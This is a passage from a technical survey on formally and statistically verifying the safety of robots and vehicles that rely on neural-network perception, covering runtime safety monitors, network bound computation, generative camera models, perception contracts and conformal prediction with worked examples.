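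A different kind of monitor estimates the danger of the robot's current situation. Cleaveland, Sokolsky and colleagues (2023), in *Conservative Safety Monitors of Stochastic Dynamical Systems*, run the model checker in advance from every cell and every command, and store the minimum probability of staying safe over the next few steps. During operation, a state estimator gives the probability of being in each cell, and the monitor averages the stored values. If the robot is in a cell with a safety probability of 0.99 with probability 0.7, and in one with 0.80 with probability 0.3, the result is

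0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.80 = 0.933.

Cleaveland and colleagues prove that such estimates do not overstate safety on average if the model is conservative, the state estimator is calibrated, and the monitor's value adds no information about safety once the true state is known. They could not prove that the model is conservative, because it describes the average behaviour of perception, so they tested this experimentally.

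The test system was a pair of simulated water tanks with noisy level sensors. Checking all 51,005 starting conditions took about 24 hours on a server, but using the stored results takes very little computation. A tank overflowed or ran empty in 74 of 500 test runs. The monitor's estimates differed from the observed frequency of safety by 0.0025 on average, compared with 0.0157 for a version that used only the estimator's single best guess. In one run that ended in an overflow at step 42, the monitor's estimate began to fall at around step 30.

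This monitor can detect a dangerous state, but its results could be wrong in a new environment. The stored probabilities include perception error rates from the old environment, and a state estimator calibrated there may be badly calibrated in the new one. The monitor therefore needs a separate check that the error rates and calibration still hold.

Any such check also takes time. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends specifying the signal, alarm threshold, response and deadline for every monitored assumption, because an alarm is useless if it comes too late to intervene safely. The consistency monitor for the mountain car used the last six observations. At ten observations per second, a road car travelling at 20 metres per second would cover 12 metres while collecting six. Monitors can also fail because of stale data or wrong thresholds, so the robot needs local protection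 that works without them.

### Assumptions that papers leave out

A team can only monitor assumptions that it has identified. Li and colleagues surveyed papers from 2014 to 2024 and sorted the stated assumptions by subject. Modelling accounted for 53.8% of the labels, while sensing and perception together accounted for 8.5%. Perception assumptions made up a smaller share of the assumptions behind safety guarantees than of those behind performance or feasibility guarantees, even though perception errors can directly cause accidents. Many safety guarantees also applied only to particular starting states.

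These shares describe what researchers write rather than what engineers do. Li and colleagues assigned the labels by hand and warn that they may have labelled some assumptions about perception as system abstraction, which is a broad category. Their search probably also over-represented work on modelling and verification, and under-represented studies of perception and deployed systems.

They recommend that authors state the sensor noise, delays and minimum detection rates on which a guarantee depends, and show how the result changes as these worsen. In the two-step braking example, the guaranteed safety probability is 0.955 if the detection rate never falls below 0.7, 0.928 if the minimum is 0.6, and 0.893 if it is 0.5.

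## Can the network and the camera be analysed directly instead of sampled?

A guarantee that relies on a minimum detection rate needs evidence for that rate. Labelled images provide this evidence only up to a confidence level, and only for the conditions in which they were collected. But a trained network is a fixed mathematical function with known weights, so software can calculate bounds on its output that hold for every input in a set, without sampling.

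### Bounding a network over a whole cell

Take a network with one input x, two hidden neurons and one output y, a braking command between 0 (none) and 1 (full):

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1).

ReLU(z) equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose x can be anything from 0 to 2 within a cell. The command rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1, so its true range is 0 to 1.

The simplest verifier bounds each neuron separately. The first neuron lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so y must lie between −1 and 2. This range is valid but far too wide, because it allows for pairs of values that the two neurons never take for the same x.

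Linear relaxation avoids most such combinations by writing the bounds in terms of x. The first neuron equals x throughout the cell. The second has a kink at x = 1, so the verifier encloses it between two straight lines:

λ(x − 1) ≤ ReLU(x − 1) ≤ x/2, for any slope λ from 0 to 1.

Subtracting the second neuron from the first gives

x/2 ≤ y ≤ x − λ(x − 1).

The lower bound is never below 0. With λ = 0 the upper bound is x, which can reach 2, but with λ = 1 it is exactly 1. Verifiers therefore search for the slopes that give the tightest bounds.

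In a deeper network, the verifier repeats this for every layer, and the looseness accumulates. Splitting the cell into smaller ones reduces the looseness. For example, if the cell is split at x = 1, the second neuron's output is a straight line on each side and needs no relaxation. The verifier can also compute exact bounds by adding a yes-or-no variable for each neuron that could be on either side of its kink, but with n such neurons it may have to search up to 2ⁿ combinations.

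### Random controllers and random motion

If the controller and the motion are deterministic, these bounds give a list of possible next cells without probabilities. Probabilities arise when the controller, the motion or the surroundings are random.

Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, analysed controllers that choose their actions at random. The network gives each action a score zⱼ, and the controller picks action j with probability

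pⱼ = e^(zⱼ) / Σ e^(zᵢ).

Suppose that, across a cell, the score for braking lies between 1 and 2 and the score for accelerating lies between −1 and 0. Braking is least likely when its own score is 1 and the other is 0, which gives a probability of 0.73. It is most likely when the scores are 2 and −1, which gives 0.95. The interval from 0.73 to 0.95 then goes into an interval MDP. (The formula in the paper uses one minus the other action's lowest score where it should use the lowest score itself. This looks like a misprint, because it can give an upper bound that is too low.)

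The tool splits a cell until its widest probability interval is narrower than a chosen threshold. It uses random samples to choose where to split but computes the final intervals by exact optimisation, so a bad sample slows the analysis without making the bound false. Bacci and Parker prove that the model's highest failure probability is an upper bound on the controller's.

The bound depends heavily on how the tool forms its cells. For a cruise-control network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, the bound on the probability of hitting the car ahead within seven steps ranged from 0.031, which took 152 minutes to compute, to 0.62, which took 29 minutes. Within a three-hour limit, the tool reached at most 20 steps for a bouncing ball, seven for cruise control and six for a pendulum. These controllers receive the exact state, so the guarantee does not cover perception errors.

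Adams, Lahijanian and Laurenti (2022), in *Formal Control Synthesis for Stochastic Neural Network Dynamic Models*, started with networks that predict a system's next state and added normally distributed noise to each prediction. Suppose that, from anywhere in the current cell, the network predicts a next distance between 31 and 33 metres, and the noise has a standard deviation of one metre. The target cell runs from 30 to 35 metres. The car is most likely to land in it when the prediction is at the centre, 32.5 metres, and least likely when the prediction is as far from the centre as possible, at 31 metres:

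- Highest probability: Φ(2.5) − Φ(−2.5) = 0.988
- Lowest probability: Φ(4) − Φ(−1) = 0.841

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For several state variables, Adams and colleagues first change coordinates so that the noise in each coordinate is independent of the others, then multiply the one-dimensional probabilities. The resulting intervals hold throughout the cell, so they don't need a confidence level or a separate widening step.

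The interval MDP then gives lower and upper bounds on the probability of meeting a requirement such as "avoid the obstacle and eventually reach the goal". Analysing a system with five state variables, modelled by networks with five hidden layers of 100 neurons, took about two hours on a laptop and produced around 15,000 cells. The guarantee applies to the network's predictions plus the assumed noise, so if the network was trained on a real vehicle's behaviour, the proof does not cover any difference between that model and the vehicle.

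### The exact region behind each output

A perception network that sorts inputs into a few classes divides its input space into regions, each with a single output. For small ReLU networks, software can calculate these regions exactly. In *Point-Based Value Iteration for POMDPs with Neural Perception Mechanisms*, Yan, Santos and colleagues (2023) did this for a car looking for a parking space in a square area. The network takes the car's two coordinates and outputs which of 16 grid squares the car is in. It has one hidden layer of 14 neurons, and its 16 outputs correspond to 62 polygons, because the boundaries it learned do not follow the grid.

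The network always gives the same output at the same position, so the randomness comes from the car's motion and from not knowing exactly where the car is. If the car is equally likely to be anywhere in a region, the probability of an output is the share of that region's area in which the network produces it. If the polygons for "square 6" cover 90% of the region, the network outputs "square 6" with probability 0.9.

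Yan and colleagues used these regions to design strategies that maximise a discounted reward, which is not the same as a safety probability. They also applied the method to an aircraft collision-avoidance system with three inputs and nine networks of 16 neurons each. Every example took less than an hour, but the number of regions grew quickly, reaching 1.4 million in a larger parking area with a network of only 15 neurons. The method also requires the system's motion to keep flat-sided regions flat-sided, so it could not handle a related system that avoids collisions by turning.

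An earlier paper, *Strategy Synthesis for Zero-Sum Neuro-Symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2022), used the same kind of partition for games between two agents. *Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Neural Perception Mechanisms* (2023) extended it to games in which an agent knows the state only through its network, and reported that working with the regions still takes a lot of computation.

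| | Numbers the network receives | Largest network | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bacci and Parker | 2 to 4 | 2 hidden layers of 64 neurons | Upper bound on the probability of failure |
| Adams and colleagues | Up to 5 | 5 hidden layers of 100 neurons | Bounds on the probability of meeting a requirement |
| Yan and colleagues | 2 or 3 | 1 hidden layer of 16 neurons | Bounds on a discounted reward |

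### Replacing the camera with a generator

A network that takes even a tiny image as input has far more inputs than these networks. Dividing the brightness of each of 128 pixels into two levels would produce 2¹²⁸ cells, and nearly all of them would contain only noise that no camera would record. A verifier therefore needs a description of the images that can occur in each state.

In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) modelled the camera by training a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN consists of a generator, which produces images, and a second network, which learns to tell them from real ones. Their generator produces an 8 × 16 pixel image from the taxiing aircraft's position and heading and two extra numbers, called latents. The latents account for differences between images from the same state, such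 as whether a dash of the centre line is visible.

Connecting the generator to the perception network and controller gives a single network with four inputs, which existing verifiers can analyse cell by cell. Katz and colleagues proved that the aircraft stays on the runway and moves close to the centre line within a few seconds, for every image the generator can produce. The training images came from a flight simulator and showed a 200-metre stretch of one runway.

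The generator had to be simple enough for the verifier to analyse, so the researchers trained a large one and then a smaller network to imitate it. Another small network, trained directly against the image judge, showed signs of producing too little variety. Less variety leaves the verifier with fewer images to check, which makes a safety proof easier to obtain but less informative.

The proofs were also very conservative. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, traced this to two causes. Within a step, the earlier method calculated the range of commands for a whole cell and combined it with the range of states as if the two were unrelated. For a braking car, that could pair the highest speed in the cell with the weakest braking, even if the controller brakes weakly only at low speeds. Between steps, the method enlarged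 the set of reachable states to include all of every cell it touched.

Cai and colleagues therefore added the equations of motion to the network as another stage, and joined several time steps into one long network before rounding. For the taxiing aircraft, the earlier method's final set of reachable states was 175% larger than theirs. They also introduced a harder benchmark, a car that uses a camera to brake for an obstacle, where the earlier method could not prove any starting state safe.

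### Scene geometry instead of a trained generator

Optics determines the image of a flat object of known shape, such as a stop sign or a runway marking. *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry, 2026) builds an image generator from the camera's focal length and resolution and the object's dimensions, with no training. The paper then uses this generator to train a network that estimates the camera's position and orientation with a proven error bound.

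Such a limit is possible because a sign of width W at distance d appears fW/d pixels wide, where f is the focal length in pixels. If f is 500 and the sign is 0.75 metres wide, it appears 12.5 pixels wide from 30 metres. If image noise can change that width by at most one pixel, a measured width of 12.5 pixels means the true distance is between 27.8 and 32.6 metres.

The proof requires the whole object to be visible and the camera to be within a given range of positions and angles. Positions that produce the same image must be close together, and the real black-and-white image may differ from the calculated one in only a limited number of pixels. In tests with a camera that records changes in brightness, the estimates for a traffic sign stayed within the proven limit. The approach replaces a trained model of the camera with a physical one, but it still assumes a limit on pixel noise in the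 real images. It also calculates images from an object's fixed shape, which most obstacles on a road don't have.

### A generator with physical latents

A GAN's latents usually have no physical meaning, so we can't tell which weather or lighting is covered by a proof for all latents between −1 and 1. Akinwande and colleagues replaced the GAN with what they call a stochastic world model, whose latents are physical quantities. For colour images of the braking scene, the only latent is the sun's altitude, which ranges from 0° to 90°.

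The model first turns the state into a set of image features h, which fix the geometry of the scene. The latent z then changes their appearance:

h → (1 + γ(z)) h + β(z).

Here γ and β are linear functions of z with a learned scale and shift for each feature channel. The model uses only operations that verifiers can bound. The product of γ(z) and h is the least usual of them, because both factors vary. If a ≥ a₀ and b ≥ b₀, then (a − a₀)(b − b₀) ≥ 0, so

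ab ≥ a₀b + b₀a − a₀b₀.

This is a linear lower bound on a product, and similar inequalities give the other limits.

Akinwande and colleagues collected images from 240 runs in CARLA, each with a fixed sun altitude, and used 150 of the runs to train the model. The model has about 29,000 parameters and trains in half a minute, whereas the GAN for the same task has 3.86 million parameters. On images from 50 held-out runs, the model's typical pixel error was 0.118 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.191 for the GAN. The comparison is biased towards the new model, because it received the true sun altitude for each image while the GAN's latents stayed at their central values.

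### How the verifier settles 10,000 cells

In the braking benchmark, the car starts up to 60 metres from the obstacle at up to 30 metres per second. One network estimates the distance from an image of 32 × 32 pixels, and another sets the brakes 20 times a second using that estimate and the true speed. A grid divides the starting states into 10,000 cells, and a cell counts as safe only if the car stops before the obstacle from every state in it, whatever values the latents take.

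The verifier tries its cheapest method first:

- Falsification simulates thousands of random starting states and latents. One confirmed crash marks the whole cell as failing.
- Forward analysis bounds the possible images, distance estimates, braking commands and next states, one step at a time.
- Refinement tunes the slopes of the linear bounds and splits the cell into smaller pieces.
- Symbolic analysis bounds several steps together, which preserves the connections between them.
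- Backward analysis calculates which states could lead to a crash, then shows that the car cannot be in any of them at some intermediate step.

| Outcome | Greyscale images (GAN) | Colour images (world model) |
|---|---|---|
| Fails in simulation | 3,464 | 3,498 |
| Proved safe by forward analysis | 2,208 | 305 |
| Proved safe by refinement | 551 | 156 |
| Proved safe by symbolic analysis | 3 | 0 |
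| Proved safe by backward analysis | 3,774 | 4,216 |
| Unresolved | 0 | 1,825 |

For greyscale images, Cai and colleagues had proved 2,669 cells safe and left 3,868, or 38%, unresolved. Akinwande and colleagues resolved all of these and found only one more failing cell. Both teams used the same GAN, so the improvement comes entirely from the verification procedure. The new verification took 1,043 hours on a graphics processor, nearly all of it spent on the previously unresolved cells.

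The high number of failing cells is weak evidence against the controller. Under full braking, this car decelerates at 7.93 m/s², so it needs about 57 metres to stop from 30 m/s. By that calculation, roughly 3,300 cells contain a state from which no controller could stop in time.

The procedure resolved over 80% of the cells in 550 hours on a colour-image benchmark that previously had no verification results. It has not yet analysed 1,822 of the 1,825 open cells, and Akinwande and colleagues estimate that finishing the analysis would bring the total to about 3,600 hours.

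The colour result also depends on replacing the attention network that estimates distance in the original benchmark with a convolutional one. The researchers made this change because verifiers bound attention networks poorly. In a separate test with a budget of ten hours, they proved 120 cells safe with the convolutional network and ten with an attention network of the original size. The attention network's average distance error was 0.17 metres, less than half the convolutional network's 0.38. For now, a team may have to give up some accuracy to get a network it can verify.

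### From every latent to a probability

The proof lets the sun's altitude change freely between 0° and 90° at every step. The real sun does not move this way, but the allowed runs include every run with a constant altitude, so the proof holds for persistent conditions without assuming that errors are independent. The sampled error tables described earlier could not provide this guarantee.

A safe cell is therefore safe with probability one in the model, however often each altitude occurs. The result is less helpful for a failing cell, because one crash at an altitude of 2° makes the cell fail even if the car almost never drives in such light. To calculate a probability, the analyst needs a distribution over the latents.

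Akinwande and colleagues do not take this step, but their model makes it possible. The analyst divides the range of altitudes into pieces, gives piece i its probability wᵢ, and runs the verifier on each. For a detector with two outputs, the detection probability p(s) at every position s in a cell then satisfies

Σ wᵢ over pieces with a proven detection ≤ p(s) ≤ 1 − Σ wᵢ over pieces with a proven miss.

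The reason is that p(s) is a weighted average over the pieces. A proven detection contributes its full weight, a proven miss contributes nothing, and an undecided piece could contribute anything in between. With invented figures, the calculation might look like this:

| Sun altitude | Probability | Verifier's result for the cell |
|---|---|---|
| 0° to 5° | 0.05 | Misses the obstacle in every image |
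| 5° to 10° | 0.10 | Undecided |
| 10° to 90° | 0.85 | Detects the obstacle in every image |

The detection probability is between 0.85 and 0.95. Splitting the undecided piece would narrow the interval, with no need for more images.

Using this interval in an interval MDP would repeat the mistake in the fog example. The model would draw a new altitude at every step and assign five consecutive misses a probability of at most 0.15⁵, or about 0.00008. But the sun barely moves during an approach, so the true probability is at least 0.05. The analyst should instead verify whole runs for each piece. If the car stops safely from a starting cell at every altitude between 10° and 90°, then a run from that cell is safe with probability at least 0.85.

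Physical latents help here because the analyst can work out how often each sun altitude occurs from the location, the date and the car's operating hours. The analyst has no similar way to look up how often a GAN latent exceeds a given value on a given road.

### Does the proof carry over to the real camera?

Each of these proofs is about images from a generator. It would extend to a real camera if, for every state, the generator could produce every image the camera could take. The behaviours the verifier checked would then include the real car's behaviour.

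No generator meets this condition exactly, since real images never match generated ones pixel for pixel. A verifier could allow for the difference by checking all images within some tolerance of each generated one. But the colour model's typical error is 0.118, so some pixels are off by more than that, and a tolerance wide enough to cover them would make the network much harder to verify.

Researchers measure fidelity instead. For each training image, Katz and colleagues use an optimiser to find the closest image the generator can produce. Akinwande and colleagues compare pixels and structure on new images, and plot the perception network's distance estimates for real and generated frames. Comparing the distance estimates is the most relevant to safety, because a patch of glare can change the network's output while altering only a few pixels.

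These measurements rely on sampling, so direct analysis removes sampling error from the study of the network but not from that of the camera. The 50 test runs contain 2,487 images, but all the images in a run share the same sun altitude and nearly the same scene. Even if the generator had reproduced all 50 runs perfectly, the true mismatch rate could still be as high as 5.8% of runs, at 95% confidence.

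The test images also come from the same simulator as the training images, and only the sun's altitude was deliberately varied, so they do not cover rain, a dirty lens or a different kind of obstacle. It is even less clear which conditions the greyscale GAN covers, because its four latents range only from −0.01 to 0.01 and do not correspond to particular conditions. Cai and colleagues state that safety with the generator does not guarantee safety in the real world. Akinwande and colleagues also do not claim that their bounds account for rounding errors in the software.

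A crash found by the verifier is easier to check on a real car than a proof of safety. A team can recreate the scenario on a test track and see whether the car crashes, but no single test can confirm that the car is safe in every condition.

### Systems built on foundation models

Some robots now use foundation models, large general-purpose networks that can interpret images and text. These models are far larger than the networks discussed here. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose verifying the parts around such a model instead of the whole model. They would verify the explicit scene description that the model passes to the planner, including its objects, positions and uncertainties. They would also verify that conversions between representations preserve safety-relevant information, and check the contracts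 that state what each component assumes and guarantees.

If a new version of the model satisfies the same contracts and output requirements, a team may not have to verify the entire robot again. The proposal is a research agenda and reports no experiments. It also doesn't solve the hardest step, which is showing that the network and camera satisfy a contract, such as a limit on the error in an estimated distance.

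## Is a bound on the perception error enough?

A limit on the error in the estimated distance can be enough to prove a braking car safe, even without figures for how often each error occurs. Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second, needs 25 metres to stop and must stop at least five metres short of an obstacle. It gets a new distance estimate every two metres. As soon as an estimate is 40 metres or less, the car brakes fully until it stops.

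This car must start braking at least 30 metres from the obstacle. It makes its last distance estimate before that point when it is between 30 and 32 metres away. If that estimate is at most eight metres too high, it cannot exceed 40 metres, so the car brakes in time. An estimate that is too low only makes the car brake early.

The eight-metre tolerance depends on the controller and the stopping distance, not on the network. Errors within it are safe however they depend on one another. For example, fog that makes every estimate seven metres too high would not cause a crash, even though persistent fog made the averaged error tables misleading.

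### Tolerances from the safety requirement

Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, turn this reasoning into an algorithm. They divide the states into cells and give each state s a set M(s) of permitted estimates. The set is a ball, and its centre and radius come from different places:

- The centre follows the network. A linear regression on labelled images predicts the network's usual output from the true value, so the centre allows for a systematic bias.
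- The radius follows the safety requirement. An optimiser finds the estimate closest to the centre that would lead to an unsafe next state from somewhere in the cell, and the radius stops just short of it.

"Unsafe" here means leaving an invariant I, a set of safe states that the vehicle would never leave if its perception were perfect. The construction ensures that

f(s, π(ŝ)) is in I, for every s in I and every ŝ in M(s).

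A vehicle that starts in I therefore stays in I as long as the network's estimates stay in the permitted sets. Hsieh and colleagues also confirmed this on the controller's C code with the program checker CBMC.

They run the network on separate test images and measure the share of estimates that fall inside the sets, which they call the precision. With at least 300 images per cell, a cell's true precision is at most 0.062 below the measured value, with 90% confidence. They do not prove that the estimates stay in the sets, and they consider such a proof well beyond current techniques.

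Their main case study is a simulated electric vehicle that keeps to a four-metre lane at 2.8 metres per second. A network called LaneNet finds the lane markings, and the software uses them to estimate the vehicle's distance from the lane's centre and its angle to the lane. The invariant requires the combined deviation in distance and angle never to grow from one step to the next. On the finest grid, with 160 cells, several cells had a precision above 90%. Precision was higher with smaller cells and with less varied roads. A second study, of a farm robot driving between rows of crops, showed the same pattern.

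Precision was lowest where the vehicle was safest, in the middle of the lane and pointing straight ahead. When a vehicle has no deviation, its deviation can only increase, so almost any perception error breaks the requirement, and the permitted set shrinks to a single point or becomes empty. The problem disappeared when Hsieh and colleagues required only that the deviation stay below a fixed limit. Precision was still low in the corners of the grid, where the vehicle was in danger.

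Hsieh and colleagues warn against interpreting precision as the probability that the vehicle is safe. Their test images cover the states and conditions uniformly, and that distribution has no established relation to what the vehicle would encounter on a road.

### Fitting the set to the network first

Later work calls such a set a perception contract. The network's estimates must lie in the set (conformance), and the loop must be safe for every estimate in the set (correctness). In *Refining Perception Contracts*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) start with conformance by fitting a set whose radius varies with the state and is large enough to contain a chosen share of the network's estimates. They then check whether the loop is safe. If it isn't, their algorithm splits the starting states, drops conditions in which the errors are large, and fits the set again.

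They applied this in simulation to an aircraft that lands by camera, starting 2.3 kilometres from the touchdown point, and to a drone that flies through a series of gates.

| | Landing | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| State variables | 6 | 12 |
| Conditions varied | Ambient light, angle of the sun | Fog, ambient light |
| Estimates inside the contract | 92.4% | 72.4% |
| Estimates inside it during simulated runs | 98.6% | 93.6% |
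| Successful runs in accepted conditions | 30 of 30 | 20 of 20 |
| Successful runs in rejected conditions | 2 of 10 | 1 of 20 |

The algorithm is good at finding dangerous conditions, some of them unexpected. It rejected one range of nearly normal ambient light because glare from the sun hid the runway features that the network uses. It accepted some darker conditions in which the sun made up for the lack of ambient light.

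The safety theorem, however, requires every estimate to lie inside the contract, and 7.6% of the landing estimates did not. The evidence that the aircraft can cope with those estimates is the 30 simulated landings, which by themselves support a success probability of at least 0.905 with 95% confidence. Li and colleagues also fit and score the contract on the same samples, which can make the conformance figures slightly optimistic. The effect is probably small for the landing system, which has about 40,000 samples.

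Estimates outside the contract can matter a great deal. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) use contracts in reverse while a car is driving, to infer from each estimate the set of true states that could have produced it. The controller then acts as if the car were in the riskiest of those states. In 45 of 54 simulated scenarios, most of them in fog and rain, the uncorrected car hit the vehicle ahead or left its lane. The correction prevented this in 33 of the 45. In the other 12, the true state was at some point outside the inferred set. On test data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time.

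### A bound from past errors

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for choosing an error bound that holds with a chosen probability. It makes no assumption about the shape of the error distribution. Suppose that nine independent test runs each provide one perception error, in metres:

0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1.6.

For N past errors and a permitted failure probability α, the bound is the error at position ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉ in the sorted list, where the brackets mean rounding up. With α = 0.2, the bound is the eighth error, 1.1 metres.

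The error of a tenth run is equally likely to have any rank among the ten. It exceeds the eighth-smallest of the other nine only if it ranks ninth or tenth, which has probability 0.2. With α = 0.05, the formula uses the tenth-smallest error, but there are only nine, so the bound is infinite. A finite 95% bound requires at least 19 runs.

The argument requires the errors to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Errors from independent runs under the same conditions are exchangeable, but errors from successive frames of one run usually are not.

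The probability of 0.8 is taken over the nine past errors and the new error together, so this guarantee is weaker than the nested one. For about 44% of such datasets, the bound covers less than 80% of future errors. A team that wants a separate confidence level for its dataset has to use a larger past error as the bound. With 400 past errors, it would need roughly the 89th percentile to be 99% confident of covering 85% of future errors.

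### One step or a whole run?

A bound that holds with probability 99% at each step may give no guarantee for a run of 100 steps. The union bound adds the failure probabilities of the steps, and 100 × 0.01 = 1. If the failures were independent, about 37% of runs would have none. If they all fell in the same runs, 99% of runs would have none. But if each run had exactly one failure, equally likely to occur at any step, every run would violate the bound, and the per-step probability does not rule this out.

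To guarantee 95% over 100 steps in this way, the bound at each step may fail with probability at most 0.0005. That requires at least 1,999 runs. With exactly 1,999, the bound for each step is the largest error observed at that step.

Calibrating on whole runs avoids the problem. The analyst records the largest error in each run and applies the conformal formula to these maxima. With probability at least 0.95, every error in a new run stays within the resulting bound, no matter how the errors depend on one another. With 1,999 runs, the bound is the 1,900th-smallest maximum, so the 99 larger maxima no longer affect it.

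A single bound for the whole run can still be too loose, because the hardest time step sets the bound for all the others. An earlier method by Cleaveland and colleagues gives the error at each time step its own weight before taking the maximum, so the bound can be tight at some steps and loose at others. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (Ma, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) uses the same weighting to bound the errors of a learned model of a robot's motion.

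### Bounds that change with the state

Perception errors often depend more on where the robot is than on how long it has been running. Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, therefore divide the state space into M regions. For each run and region, they record the largest error that occurred while the robot was there, and set the region's bound so that it fails with probability at most α/M. Adding up over the regions gives

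Pr[ the error stays within its region's bound at every step ] ≥ 1 − α.

The union bound now covers a few regions instead of every time step. With seven regions and α = 0.05, 139 runs through each region are enough for finite bounds.

A tool called Verisig then calculates the reachable sets, which contain every state the robot could be in at each step if its errors stay within the bounds. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, a run is safe with probability at least 1 − α.

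Waite and colleagues tested the method on a mountain car that estimates its position from blurred images but knows its true velocity. They used 500 of the 2,000 calibration runs to choose the regions and the other 1,500 to set the bounds. With seven regions, the widest reachable set over 90 steps was 0.115 units across, on a track 1.8 units long. The time-based method's widest set was 0.225 units across, but it took a fifth of the computing time. The regions slow the calculation because a reachable set that straddles a boundary splits into branches, and Verisig has to compute each one.

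*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* repeated the comparison with a better-tuned version of the time-based method, whose widest set was 0.177. It also compared the methods on a small simulated racing car that uses a laser scanner to take a corner. The total reachable areas were almost equal, at 2.456 and 2.469 square metres. The state-based bounds proved that the car stays about 21 centimetres from the walls, compared with 20 for the time-based bounds. The state-based bounds also covered 97.5% of test runs, more than the required 95%, probably because the union bound over regions is conservative.

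### When the robot acts on the bound

Waite and colleagues' guarantee holds only if the calibration runs and the new run use the same controller. They use their bounds only for analysis, so the car drives exactly as it did during data collection. They leave data from a different controller to future work.

The bound may stop holding once a robot uses it to steer. *Perceive With Confidence* (Dixit, Mei and colleagues, 2024) studies a four-legged robot that walks through a room full of chairs. A pre-trained network draws a box around each chair, and conformal prediction determines how much to enlarge the boxes. But the enlarged boxes make the robot take a different route, from which it sees the chairs at new angles and may make new kinds of errors. Those errors are not exchangeable with the errors used to choose the enlargement.

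Their remedy is to calibrate on rooms instead of routes. For each calibration room, they find the smallest enlargement that makes the boxes contain every chair from every position the robot might take, though in practice they check only a fixed sample of positions. The route no longer matters, because the enlargement covers the worst viewpoint in the room. The robot can also treat only the space shared by all its boxes so far as occupied, so the large boxes don't block its way for long.

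In a real room, the robot avoided collisions in 27 of 30 trials (90%), each with a different arrangement of chairs, and the guaranteed rate was 85%. This result is consistent with the guarantee but does not confirm it, because the 95% interval runs from 73% to 98%. The method enlarged the boxes by 0.73 metres. A version calibrated on the average over positions enlarged them by only 0.02 metres, and with it the robot hit a chair in half of the trials. Dixit and colleagues calibrated in simulation, so the guarantee holds for real rooms only if the simulated rooms represent them. It also requires that the chairs stay still and that the robot know its own position.

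### What a set loses

A set records which errors can occur but not how often, so it is useless for a detector that outputs only "obstacle" or "no obstacle". If the detector can ever miss an obstacle, the set contains both outputs, and in the worst case the car never brakes. With an interval MDP in which the detection probability is at least 0.7 per image, one can still prove that the car detects the obstacle in at least one of five images with probability at least about 0.998.

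Rare large errors cause a similar problem for continuous estimates. Suppose that each distance estimate in the opening example independently has a 99% chance of being within one metre of the truth, and is otherwise up to 20 metres too high. Over 100 estimates, 63% of runs contain at least one large error, so an error bound that holds for 95% of whole runs may have to be as high as 20 metres. The proof then fails, because the car can tolerate errors of only up to eight metres. Yet the car gets at least four estimates between 39 and 30 metres from the obstacle, and one good estimate among them is enough to make it brake. The probability that all four are bad is 0.01⁴, or one in a hundred million.

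An interval MDP can account for this recovery, but if fog made the large errors occur together, the figure of one in a hundred million would be wrong. A bound calibrated on whole runs would still be valid. The set is therefore better when errors are persistent but moderate, and the interval MDP is better when they are large, brief and unrelated.

### Contracts that combine proofs and tests

A bound on the perception error covers one part of a system, and the evidence for the other parts may be of a different kind. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for combining these kinds of evidence. Users describe the environment in Scenic, a programming language for defining probability distributions over scenes. They then divide the system into components and write an assume-guarantee contract for each, which states what the component must do if certain assumptions hold.

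The main example is a car with automatic emergency braking. A regulator requires it to keep a minimum distance from the car in front in a given percentage of cases, with a given confidence, which is a nested guarantee. Three contracts support this requirement:

- The perception system estimates the distance to within a stated error.
- The controller brakes fully if the estimated distance is below a threshold that depends on speed.
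- Full braking reduces the speed by at least a stated amount.

A user can prove in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, that the controller meets its contract and that the three contracts together imply the requirement. The tool tracks which proofs, tests and assumptions support each conclusion.

The perception system has a radar, a laser sensor and a camera with a neural network, and outputs the median of their three estimates. The radar's manufacturer guarantees its accuracy if the car in front is wide enough, and the laser sensor's manufacturer guarantees its accuracy if there is no rain or snow. When both conditions hold, at least two of the three estimates are within the stated error. The median must then be within it too, because if the median were too high, two estimates would be too high. This proves the contract for those conditions without any knowledge of the network, so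 the simulations can focus on the other conditions.

Each contract of this kind holds with at least a certain probability and confidence. For example, if the perception contract holds in at least 99% of runs and the braking contract in at least 99.9%, both hold in at least 98.9% of runs. Vin and colleagues prove rules for combining such figures.

In both case studies, the braking system and a drone, this approach gave stronger guarantees than testing the whole system with the same amount of computation. To see where the gain comes from, suppose, with invented figures, that the team can run 3,000 simulations, none of them fails, and the manufacturers' guarantees cover 70% of scenes.

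| | Testing every kind of scene | Proof for 70%, tests for the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Simulations per kind of scene | 3,000 across all scenes | 3,000 in the uncovered 30% |
| Failure probability in the tested scenes, at 95% confidence | at most 0.001 | at most 0.001 |
| Failure probability over all scenes | at most 0.001 | at most 0.0003 |

Testing alone would need about 10,000 simulations without a failure to reach the same bound. The advantage over testing alone depends on the manufacturers' guarantees being true and on the Scenic program generating difficult scenes as often as they occur in real traffic. If rain and narrow vehicles made up 60% of real traffic instead of 30%, the bound would double.

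After a change, a team only has to test or prove the affected components again. But if the controller changes, earlier perception test results remain valid only if the tested runs also represent how the car now drives.

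## Can the same models be used to make a robot safer?

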